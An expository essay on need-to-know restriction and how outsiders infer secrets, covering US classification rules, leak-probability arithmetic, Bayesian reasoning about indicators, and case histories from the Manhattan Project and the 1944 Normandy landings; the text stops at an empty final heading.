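# Need-to-know restriction and the inference of secrets, from the Manhattan Project to unreleased AI models

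## How need-to-know restriction works and how restricted facts are inferred

Need-to-know restriction is the practice of giving each member of an organisation only the secrets their work requires. Armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on it, and companies use it for trade secrets and, lately, for unreleased AI models. It limits the number of people who could pass a secret on. It is less effective against inference, in which someone who was never told the secret works it out from what they can still observe, such as a full car park at midnight or a colleague who stops talking about his job. An observable sign that is more likely when the restricted fact is true than when it is false is called an indicator.

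The need-to-know rule is older than modern classification markings and levels. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, finds it in British Army regulations of 1868, under which only people entrusted with the duties of an office could see that office's records. In the 1880s the Admiralty applied the idea to manufacturing by ordering the parts of a new torpedo from different companies, so that no contractor's employee would know enough to build the whole weapon. Restricting knowledge within Britain gave only limited protection. By one account, only three or four officials knew the full principle of the earlier Whitehead torpedo as Britain made it, but Whitehead had also sold the secrets of its manufacture to France and Austria.

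The US Army and Navy borrowed heavily from the British when they set up their own classification system during the First World War. Britain's present system has three markings, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Much like the American system, it separates trust from need. Vetting clears a person to a level, and the person's job determines which material at that level they may see.

### Clearance, need to know and compartments

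The American rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, judging by *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. Under the order, people may see classified information only if an agency head or a designee has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know that particular information.

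A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. It comes in three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) matches to the sensitivity of what the holder may see. A clearance alone does not give access, because the holder must also need the information for their work. Under the Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, an undated guidance sheet, the person asking must request only what the work requires, and the person holding the information must find out enough to judge whether the request meets that condition. This can be awkward when the person asking is a friend who used to work on the same programme. His clearance may be intact, but his need ended when he changed jobs, so he has no claim to be kept up to date. The Marine Corps concedes that people find this hard because they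 like to be friendly and helpful.

Even this is too loose for some secrets, because it leaves the judgement to whoever holds the document. The government puts such secrets in a compartment, a body of information open only to people named on its access list, no matter what clearance others hold. According to the Congressional Research Service, sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources, methods and processes, while special access programmes cover highly sensitive projects. Only a few officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create a special access programme. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows one only if the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary security is insufficient, or if a statute requires it.

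Special access programmes are nested. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) puts "umbrellas" at the top, compartments beneath them and sub-compartments beneath those. A person admitted at one tier also gets access to everything below it, unless the director of the department's central office for these programmes makes an exception. People on the access lists near the top could therefore reveal the most.

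### One person's way in and out

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out how people gain access to secret programmes. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance cannot nominate herself for a secret aircraft programme, even if it wants her skills. Someone already inside the programme must nominate her and explain in writing why she needs access. She answers a screening questionnaire, and she must be a US citizen, hold a final clearance and be enrolled in continuous vetting, the ongoing checks on cleared people. If she fails any requirement except citizenship, her nominator can send a "letter of compelling need" to the central office that manages special access programmes for her part of the department, but a refusal from that office is final.

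A vetting official then checks her papers against the clearance database. This official may recommend a closer look but cannot disqualify her. The programme's security officer assesses her need to know unless she answered "yes" to any question on her questionnaire. In that case, the programme's government manager assesses it, and the security officer asks counterintelligence staff about the risk she might pose. A government employee called the access approval authority makes the decision, and can refuse her because she is ineligible, because she has no need to know, or because of a risk peculiar to the programme. The approver has to record the reason for a refusal, and the nominator may try again with a better justification.

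The seniority of the approver depends on the programme, and so does the test for "need". For what the Department of Defense calls Joint Force Integration programmes, approval can be delegated to the lowest practical level. The approver considers whether the candidate could help separate but related programmes work together, which is a much looser test than whether her own task requires the information. For Strategic Enabler programmes, approval stays with the central office or the programme manager, and the approver is not allowed to consider whether the candidate could help in this way.

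Once approved, the engineer is "read in", which means she signs an agreement and is briefed on what the programme protects and how to protect it. If she refuses to sign, she gets no access. While she has access, she recertifies her questionnaire every year, reports private foreign travel 30 days ahead and may face a polygraph. If she refuses the polygraph, she loses access at once, pending review. A separate Intelligence Community directive (2008), which the agencies amended in 2018, sets the eligibility standards for sensitive compartmented information.

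Her access ends when her work no longer requires it, and normally also if an assignment or leave takes her away for more than 180 days. A security officer debriefs her and reminds her that the agreement still binds her, which it does unless the government releases her in writing. The officer also tells her what she may put on her résumé, apparently to guard against inference, since an unusual specialism listed with a place and a date can point to a programme. The security officer can also suspend her access, after consulting the approver, if there is a problem rather than a change of job. The central office then decides whether to revoke it, and she can ask for reconsideration.

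### Why the number of people matters

Let *p* be the chance that any one person discloses the secret in a year, and let *n* be the number of people who know it. Each person keeps quiet with probability 1−*p*. If the people act independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disclosure in the year is

1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 10% for 100 people and about 63% for 1,000. Risk also accumulates over time, reaching about 63% for 100 people who hold the secret for ten years. The number *n* includes people who have left, because a debriefing ends their access but they still remember the secret. If a programme with 100 posts replaces 20 people a year, about 300 people know its secret after a decade, and its yearly risk has risen from 10% to 26%.

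The Department of Defense allows its programmes to cap the number of posts that carry access. Security staff and system administrators count towards the cap. This is sensible, since someone who administers a server may be able to read what is on it.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people in one organisation share managers, pay and grievances, and one disclosure may embarrass or encourage the rest. Suppose that half of all organisations are contented and have a *p* of zero, while the other half are unhappy and have a *p* of 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a disclosure from a randomly chosen organisation of 1,000 people is now about 43% instead of 63%, because disclosures are concentrated in the unhappy organisations. In an unhappy organisation of that size, the chance is 86%.

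The 0.1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. In a 2016 paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic science at the FBI. From the case most favourable to secrecy, he calculated a *p* of about four in a million per year, some 250 times lower than 0.1%. With that value, the formula above gives 1,000 people a 0.4% risk of disclosure within a year, and the risk reaches 50% at roughly 170,000 people.

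Critics objected that Grimes could use only secrets that had been exposed, and that including those still being kept would lower his estimate. They also objected to his headcounts. For the surveillance programmes, he counted the agency's whole staff of about 30,000, though far fewer can have known what Snowden revealed. If only a tenth of the staff knew, *p* for that case would be about ten times higher. These errors run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Even without them, three cases would be too few to support a firm estimate. The formula is useful for showing how risk grows with the number of people who know a secret, but not for estimating the risk in any actual programme.

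Compartments reduce how much each leak reveals, but not the chance that something leaks. If an organisation divides 1,000 people into ten compartments of 100, each with its own secret, each secret has about a 10% chance of getting out in a year. The chance that at least one of the ten gets out is still 63%, because there are still 1,000 people who might talk. The few people who can see across all ten compartments are the exception, and the risk of losing all ten secrets at once depends on how many of them there are.

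### Disclosure, theft and inference

This arithmetic concerns disclosure, in which someone who holds the fact passes it, deliberately or carelessly, to someone who should not have it. In a theft, the holder passes nothing on, and a spy photographs the papers or an intruder copies the files. An insider who copies documents unrelated to his job and gives them to a newspaper commits both theft and disclosure. The Marine Corps also warns its people to think before they put classified material on a network, because everyone with an account has the clearance but many may not need to know it.

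An observer can infer a restricted fact without anyone leaking or stealing it. The observer starts from information that does not state the fact, much of it public, and estimates how likely the fact is to be true. Vetting people and keeping access lists short do not change what outsiders can see. These restrictions can even create more evidence, because setting up a new compartment means that doors are newly locked and people stop attending their usual meetings. Insiders without access to the compartment are well placed to notice these changes because they know the normal routine. Governments argue, under what is called the mosaic theory, that they may withhold individually harmless items because the items together would reveal a secret.

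### How much an indicator tells an observer

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an air force will carry out a strike tonight. Strikes happen on 2% of nights, which is the base rate, or how often they happen before anyone considers an indicator. The observer sees that the car park at headquarters is full late this evening, as it is on 60% of strike nights and 10% of other nights.

Over 1,000 nights there will be 20 strikes, and the car park will be full on 12 of those nights. It will also be full on 98 of the 980 nights without a strike. So the car park is full on 110 nights, and there is a strike on 12 of them, which makes the probability of a strike tonight 12/110, or about 11%. An observer who answers "60%" has confused the probability that the car park is full on a strike night with the probability of a strike when the car park is full.

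Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after the indicator = odds before it × (chance of the indicator if the fact is true ÷ chance of it if the fact is false).

Before the indicator appears, the odds of a strike are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 60% ÷ 10% = 6, so the odds afterwards are 6 to 49, which is 11% again. A second indicator of the same strength multiplies the odds by another six, to 36 to 49, or 42%. A third raises them to 216 to 49, or about an 82% chance of a strike, even though any one of the indicators alone would be a false alarm about nine times in ten.

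The base rate matters as much as the signs do. In a crisis, when the observer has reason to expect a strike on one night in five, a single full car park raises the probability of a strike that night to 60%.

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if, among strike nights and among ordinary nights taken separately, seeing one indicator does not make another more likely. Real indicators often fail this test. Suppose the second sign is lit office windows, which also appear on 60% of strike nights and 10% of others. Both signs are caused by staff working late, which they may do to prepare a budget as well as a strike. When the car park is full, the windows are lit on 90% of strike nights and 70% of ordinary ones. Seeing them lit then multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, and raises the probability of a strike from 11% to 14%. If the signs had been independent, it would have risen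 to 42%. If the windows were lit on exactly the nights when the car park was full, they would add no information. An observer who counts ten signs of late working as ten separate pieces of evidence will be very confident that a strike is coming, and will usually be wrong.

The organisation can lower the likelihood ratio itself. If it fills the headquarters car park on 60% of ordinary nights too, the ratio falls to one and the observer learns nothing from seeing it full. Operations security, or OPSEC, is the practice of finding and reducing such indicators.

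An empty car park is also evidence. It occurs on 40% of strike nights and 90% of others, so it cuts the probability of a strike from 2% to about 0.9%. The absence of activity can also raise the probability. Suppose the crews at an airbase chat on an open radio channel on 90% of ordinary nights but only 30% of strike nights, because their commanders have ordered silence. Silence is then seven times as likely on a strike night (70% against 10%), and an observer who hears nothing should raise the probability of a strike from 2% to 12.5%. The order to keep the secret produces the indicator, but only someone who had listened on ordinary nights would notice it.

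## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. In March 1942 President Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*, project leaders came to treat this as an order to hide even the project's existence. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge that September. He wanted to keep the work secret from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union (although it was an ally), and most of Congress, which could have cut off funding.

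At its peak in mid-1944 the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people, according to a once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein analysed on his blog, Restricted Data. Construction workers at one site left at a rate of 20% a month, and Wellerstein estimates that the project had made about 485,000 hires by August 1945, though some people may have been hired twice. If all 125,000 workers had known about the bomb, the chance of a disclosure would have been about 39% a year, even at the very low rate per person that Grimes calculated. At a rate of 0.1% per person per year, the project could have expected 125 disclosures a year. Groves therefore had to keep the number who knew far below the number on the payroll.

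### What each person knew

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and said each man should know everything he needed to do his job and nothing else. The regulations behind this, set out in the National Counterintelligence Center's government history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, also required managers to put employees in small teams that did not discuss one another's tasks. Eleven days after Groves took over, the Office of War Information told federal agencies that nobody was entitled to classified information by office or position alone, a rule that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under Executive Orders*. Groves applied the same principle to officers and members of Congress.

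At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the project separated uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Operators in the electromagnetic plant there turned knobs to keep a needle within its proper range. Officials gave the plant's workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned them that they were being told this only to help them do their jobs. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors made plutonium, the other bomb material. Most workers knew only about what happened at their own site, and generally did not know what their own building made.

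Suppliers could also infer a plant's purpose from its blueprints or from a large order for an unusual material. The Army split up the blueprints so that no single person saw much of the whole. It also required contractors to make and assemble equipment in different places, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms. The Admiralty had done much the same with its torpedo some sixty years earlier.

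A section head at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which did the research for the reactors, generally knew that the goal was a bomb but could not freely ask about its design. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, the Chicago director, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to decide what the two laboratories could tell each other. They allowed only information that would help the work at both places, named the people who could exchange it, and excluded details of production reactors, weapons and schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that the physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself.

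Senior physicists at Los Alamos knew much more. In April 1943 Robert Serber gave the first arrivals a series of lectures on how the bomb was supposed to work. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia, which the Nuclear Museum describes as his answer to problems that separate groups could not solve alone. Wellerstein reads Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo on circulating information as an attempt at a middle way between the free exchange that most scientists wanted and Groves's rule. The risk of sharing information was easier to accept because Los Alamos was isolated and small, with at most a couple of thousand people according to the project's employment graph. Still, only Groves knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

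Despite the need-to-know restrictions, classified information reached unauthorised people in more than 1,500 cases, according to the project's official history, which also records about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Chicago Bible college, which they judged harmless.

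If the 1,500 cases built up over about two years, with around 100,000 people at work, the rate was 0.75 cases per 100 workers per year, more than seven times the 0.1% used for illustration above. The figure is rough because not everyone who talked was an employee and agents must have missed some cases. Still, it helps explain why Groves wanted most of his workers to know very little that they could reveal.

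### What the compartments cost

Scientists objected to compartmentalisation more than to any other part of the security system. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said that people in different compartments had not put together what they knew, and so had not realised that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a weapon.

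Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain in the spring of 1940 that a bomb needed a feasible amount of uranium-235, but American officials were persuaded only in the second half of 1941, after British reports reached them. If this is the delay Szilard meant, most of it came before Groves took charge. The civilian committee then running American uranium research had adopted strict compartmentalisation in June 1940, so Szilard may well be right to blame the policy. But the committee was also slow and doubtful, and his testimony is not enough to separate the two causes.

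Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, objected so strongly to Groves's compartmentalisation policy that he left Los Alamos after about a month. He wrote that it was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". People who had every reason to support Groves complained more mildly. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be exempt from the compartments. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos would prove too strict. British officials thought the Americans had compartmentalised the work too far for it to run efficiently, and found that the Americans also used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from Britain.

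Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, gave more specific evidence in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium in solution without knowing how easily it could start a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a far smaller quantity is dangerous when wet. The Army had assumed the staff were safe because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and Feynman went to inspect the storerooms. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army resisted, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the material behaved. The Army relented, Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

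Feynman's other example is the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's punched-card calculating machines. They had technical training, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and by Feynman's account they began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. After taking nine months to solve three problems, they solved nine in three months.

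That ninefold increase in speed probably overstates the effect of telling the soldiers the purpose of their work. Feynman was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and the group had also learned to run several problems through the machines at once. Still, the soldiers devised some of the improved methods after learning the purpose. The Oak Ridge case is stronger, because the missing fact was specific and the plant might have had a fatal accident without it.

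Groves defended compartments on the grounds that they made the work faster as well as safer. He wrote that they made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity at the Army's expense. He was concerned about delay. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer because he thought him "absolutely essential to the project", despite an Army investigator's suspicion that Oppenheimer was still connected with the Communist Party. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was one of many critical components that Groves had to bring together.

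He was probably right about the woman at the control panel, who could watch her needle without knowing what the uranium was for. His rule works much less well for people who have to spot unforeseen problems. Someone has to decide in advance what each worker needs to know, and the officials who decided this at Oak Ridge did not know about the danger themselves. James Franck, a physicist who had worked in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but added that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

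### Spies who needed to know

Compartments offered little protection against a spy whose job required knowing the secret. Counterintelligence agents found Soviet informants at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944. The laboratories dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into harmless postings where it could watch them. But the agents learned about the spies at Los Alamos only after the war. The project's historians wrongly believed that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak, a claim that Aftergood (2014) found on a page the government had accidentally withheld.

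Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation and worked on the theory of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist who was 18 when the laboratory hired him, worked on implosion experiments. Both had authorized access to the secret work, and both gave the Soviet Union information about the design. The National Counterintelligence Center dates Fuchs's first delivery to June 1945, but he confessed in 1950 that he had begun years earlier in Britain. Hall approached the Soviets himself in the autumn of 1944. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet cables, but the government never prosecuted him.

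David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, also passed on information. He knew about the parts his shop made and could draw a rough sketch of a mould for the explosives, but compartmentalization had kept him from learning enough to explain the physics of the bomb. Fuchs could give the Soviets the principle and many of the dimensions because he needed them for his calculations. Stricter rules might have kept him from learning about other groups' work, but they would also have limited the exchange that Oppenheimer thought essential. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

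### The missing papers

Physicists had tried to restrict knowledge of fission before the Army was involved. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. When Szilard proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in early 1939, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In March their experiments showed that splitting uranium released neutrons, which might split more uranium. Germany had just occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider arrangement. Authors would still submit papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts privately.

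British physicists agreed to support the plan to withhold fission results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published the discovery of the neutrons released in fission and refused to hold back further results. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and research money to rivals who broke it. Even if everyone kept to it, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

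Physicists achieved fairly complete censorship only after a National Research Council committee, formed in April 1940, persuaded most American scientists to withhold sensitive papers. By then, published research had shown that neutrons split uranium, that each fission releases two or three more neutrons, and that uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions most readily. They withheld findings that carbon was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, that reactors could produce plutonium, and that it was feasible to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The censorship therefore hid much of the evidence that a bomb was practical, though the idea of one was already public. It was voluntary, unlike the later "born secret" rule, under which American law treats such information as secret from the moment it exists.

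In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the results, according to Scientific Russia's short profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov was unusually well placed to notice, because two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and no American had responded to this important result.

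Flerov reasonably and correctly inferred from the lack of fission papers in the journals that someone was building a bomb. Many physicists had left their usual subjects for radar and other war work, which would have reduced the number of fission papers even without a bomb project. But Flerov knew how fast the field had been moving, and that shift did not easily explain why a subject with such obvious military uses had disappeared so completely.

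Its effect is harder to establish. Flerov sent Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and received no answer. He then wrote to Stalin, but it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, notes that shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported British and American work on a fission weapon. These reports came before the letter and contained information that no one could have worked out from journals.

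The Wilson Center credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the small weapons programme that Stalin began in late 1942 and early 1943. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, later called the American silence one of the foundations of the Soviet belief that a bomb was under way (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books). The silence probably mattered as corroboration, because spies' reports can be planted and the missing papers were separate evidence for the same conclusion. There is no good evidence that Flerov's letter started the programme by itself. Kurchatov was still pleading for more support in September 1944.

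### Guesses from outside the project

American censors faced the same difficulty with newspapers. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to comply voluntarily with a request not to mention atomic energy, uranium, heavy water and several related subjects. Groves had feared that the request might do more harm than good, presumably because thousands of journalists would learn from it which words were sensitive. The censors also persuaded him to allow some local news about Oak Ridge and Hanford. The government had moved many people off their land at Hanford, and complete silence about that would have attracted more attention than ordinary reports.

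Some stories still got through. Late in 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted a state official saying that the Oak Ridge works was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article by Jack Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, estimated the site's population, and reported explosions and a rule that no mechanic could finish a piece of work. His guesses about the site's purpose included chemical weapons and a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Los Alamos officers thought he had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*.

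Wellerstein considers the article the worst press leak of the project, because a spy who ignored what it said about an engine-stopping beam could have learned that a physicist was running a large, heavily guarded weapons laboratory. Groves had the follow-up stories stopped. He also considered having Raper drafted, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. There is no sign that Germany or Japan used the article.

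Congress had a different clue, the budget. When the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, the War Department had to brief seven congressional leaders, who helped hide the money from their colleagues. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who was not among the seven, wrote to the Secretary of War that he had heard of a scheme for "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel thought this far-fetched and threatened to air his concerns in public. Officials talked him out of it by promising a visit to some outlying installations, and in May he was one of five congressmen who toured Oak Ridge. His information, part leak and part rumour, gained him more access than his seat on the Appropriations Committee had.

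Seven Indian scientists on an official tour of the United States caused a similar alarm early that year when they asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Groves's staff looked for a leak. The visitors said that they had deduced the project's existence, as any technical person could have done. They could plausibly have deduced that a bomb was being built, since the basic physics had been public since 1939. But they could not have deduced the plant's location from physics, so they had probably also read or heard something about the site.

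The best-known alarm was over Cleve Cartmill's short story "Deadline", which appeared in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* and described a uranium-235 bomb and the problem of separating the material for it. Security officers wanted to know who had talked. Cartmill told them that he had taken most of the technical detail from letters by his editor, John Campbell, and the rest from general knowledge, according to a passage of the investigation report on the website Lynceans. Campbell had used published science. Benford (1995) points out in *Old Legends* that the bomb would not have worked. Robert Heinlein had already written in 1941 about a secret uranium-235 bomb project, according to Bunk.

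Cartmill and Campbell had worked out what a bomb might be like without needing to know that anyone was building one. The officers seem to have taken the story's close match with secret work as a sign of a leak, but the match was weak evidence, because anyone who had read the physics journals of 1939 would have written about uranium-235 with or without one. The story changed nothing in the project. Campbell probably learned more from the investigation than from the story, since intelligence officers do not usually ask magazine editors where their stories come from.

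Eastman Kodak found physical traces of the Trinity test, in which the project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Some of the fallout drifted more than a thousand miles to Indiana, where it contaminated river water that a mill used to make strawboard for packing film. The film later came out fogged. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, found that the radioactivity did not match radium, which had contaminated packing material earlier in the war. In a 1949 paper in the *Physical Review*, he identified the contaminant as a fission product and traced it to the test.

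The dates make it very unlikely that Kodak discovered the bomb before the public did, although that is a popular version of the story. The mill made the contaminated strawboard on 6 August 1945, the day President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Webb inferred that fallout from the test had travelled halfway across the country, but this inference had no effect on the wartime project. It mattered more in 1951, when fallout from tests in Nevada came down in the snow on Kodak's home city of Rochester, New York. After Kodak complained, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to warn film manufacturers before future tests so that they could protect their materials.

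## The Normandy landings of 1944

On 6 June 1944, American, British and Canadian troops crossed the English Channel and landed on five beaches in Normandy, in German-occupied France. The whole operation was code-named Overlord, and the crossing and assault were code-named Neptune. The Allies could not hide their preparations as Groves had hidden Los Alamos, because well over a million soldiers had gathered in Britain, among civilians and within range of German aircraft. The Germans had been expecting an invasion for months, but the Allies could still hope to hide its date and place.

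### The BIGOT list

BIGOT was a compartment for papers that could reveal the landing places, the date or the size of the force. These papers carried the word BIGOT, and only people on a matching list could read them. Nobody is sure where the word came from. One story is that officers travelling to the 1942 invasion of North Africa had "TO GIB", for Gibraltar, on their orders, and someone reversed the letters. Another is that it was an acronym for the invasion of German-occupied territory, but planners had already put BIGOT on a map for the 1943 landings in Sicily.

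People on the list carried special identity cards to enter the plan rooms, which sentries guarded day and night (Balkoski, *I Could Cheerfully Shoot the Offender*, 2014). Copies of the papers had numbers, presumably so that security officers could trace a missing one. IX Troop Carrier Command's *Operation Neptune-Bigot* (1944), the order of 31 May for flying two American airborne divisions to Normandy, has both the marking and a copy number on its first page.

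Some people on the list were quite junior. Kyrle Farmer, a young Canadian pilot, handled maps and plans for 83 Group, an air force formation preparing for the invasion. His wife, Win Farmer, writes in *The BIGOT List* that his superiors would not let him fly again or leave Britain until the Allies were firmly established in Europe. This was presumably because a pilot who came down in France could be interrogated. He first told her about the list in 1987. Rank alone did not give access. George Elsey, an American naval officer, recalled a junior colleague turning King George VI away from a ship's intelligence centre because nobody had told him that the King was a Bigot.

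Few people knew the plans at the start of 1944, but the number grew as headquarters passed them to the units that would carry them out. In the last two weeks before the landings, commanders briefed about 150,000 assault troops on their tasks. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% per person per year, a group that size would produce about six disclosures in two weeks. To prevent leaks, the Allies locked the troops into camps behind barbed wire, kept local people away from the fence, and held all letters until after the landings, so the soldiers could tell almost nobody outside.

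Before the camps were sealed, the main protection was fear of punishment. In April Major General Henry Miller, who ran supply and maintenance for the US Ninth Air Force, told nurses at a London hotel party that the invasion would come before 15 June. Miller denied it, but three witnesses had heard him, including the US Army's chief intelligence officer in Britain. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander and a friend of Miller's from West Point, sent him home at reduced rank.

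Civilians near the ports could see a great deal without being told anything. From 1 April the British government banned visitors from the coast between Land's End and East Anglia, which officials expected to affect 600,000 people a month. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, objected that the zone was too wide. His officials replied with a list of equipment that visitors would otherwise see, including the artificial harbours and the amphibious tanks. The ban also did not show where the troops were going, because the zone was wide enough to cover the ports facing Calais as well as those facing Normandy.

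### The missing officers of Exercise Tiger

On the night of 27–28 April, nine fast German torpedo boats attacked eight landing ships off the coast of Devon. They sank two and damaged a third, and the death toll is usually given as 749. The ships were taking part in Exercise Tiger, a rehearsal at Slapton Sands, which planners had chosen because it resembled Utah, one of the two American beaches in Normandy.

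The Germans had inferred much beforehand. On 25 April, reconnaissance crews saw more than 200 trucks at one anchorage and many landing ships around Southampton, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Exercise Tiger* (2019). Radio interception confirmed some of this, and intelligence officers made a broadly correct estimate that the ships could carry tens of thousands of men. They did not know what the ships were practising. One of the torpedo boat officers told American Heritage (1985) that his crew had at first mistaken the landing ships for tankers or destroyers.

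Allied commanders feared that the attackers had learned much more. Ten officers on the BIGOT list had sailed with the convoy, and a torpedo boat might have pulled one of them from the water. Intelligence officers checked the survivors and the lists of the dead until they had accounted for all ten. Other men in the exercise knew parts of the plan, so headquarters ordered a check on every participant. Divers entered the wrecks and took identity tags from the bodies to compare with the unit rolls.

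Later accounts agree about the ten officers but differ on how serious the danger was. The British government historians' *D-Day is one of the best known invasions in history* (2019) reports that the officers carried copies of the detailed plans and that the Allies considered calling off the invasion. Charles MacDonald, a former US Army historian, mentions neither in a 1988 article now in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Navy Department Library*, writing only that the officers knew the beaches and that all of them drowned. His more cautious account is probably more reliable. The British historians also report that friendly fire killed 110 men on the beach the day before the officers died. Gary Sterne, who has worked through the original casualty lists, found no deaths there, according to South Hams Today's *Uncovered documents name missing men of Exercise Tiger*.

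The torpedo boats had taken no prisoners, because their crews survived by attacking at speed and not stopping. But a week after the attack, Allied intelligence learned that German troops were moving into Normandy, as the Allies would have expected if a captured officer had talked. American Heritage attributes the move to German eavesdropping on Allied radio traffic ashore. It was too late to change the plan, and the reinforcement turned out to be moderate.

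Headquarters also tried to hide the attack itself. At an American military hospital in Dorset, the commander told 40 medical officers and 80 nurses to treat several hundred cold and injured men without asking them any questions. He threatened to court-martial anyone who talked, and counterintelligence troops with bayonets surrounded the site. The staff did not learn what had happened, but they must have realized that something had gone badly wrong. One of the doctors, Ralph Greene, was still curious enough to track down survivors in the 1980s. Headquarters had disclosed the attack in a press release in July 1944, which MacDonald cites against later claims of a forty-year cover-up.

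Secrecy may have contributed to some of the deaths that night. The planners wanted radio silence except in immediate danger, and the landing ships were on a different frequency from their escort, so they never heard the warning that torpedo boats were nearby. The Naval History and Heritage Command partly blames caution about using the radio. But the frequencies differed because of a mistake in the written orders, and one of the two escorts was in port with a hole in its hull. Better coordination could have fixed both problems without revealing where the invasion would land.

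### The crossword answers

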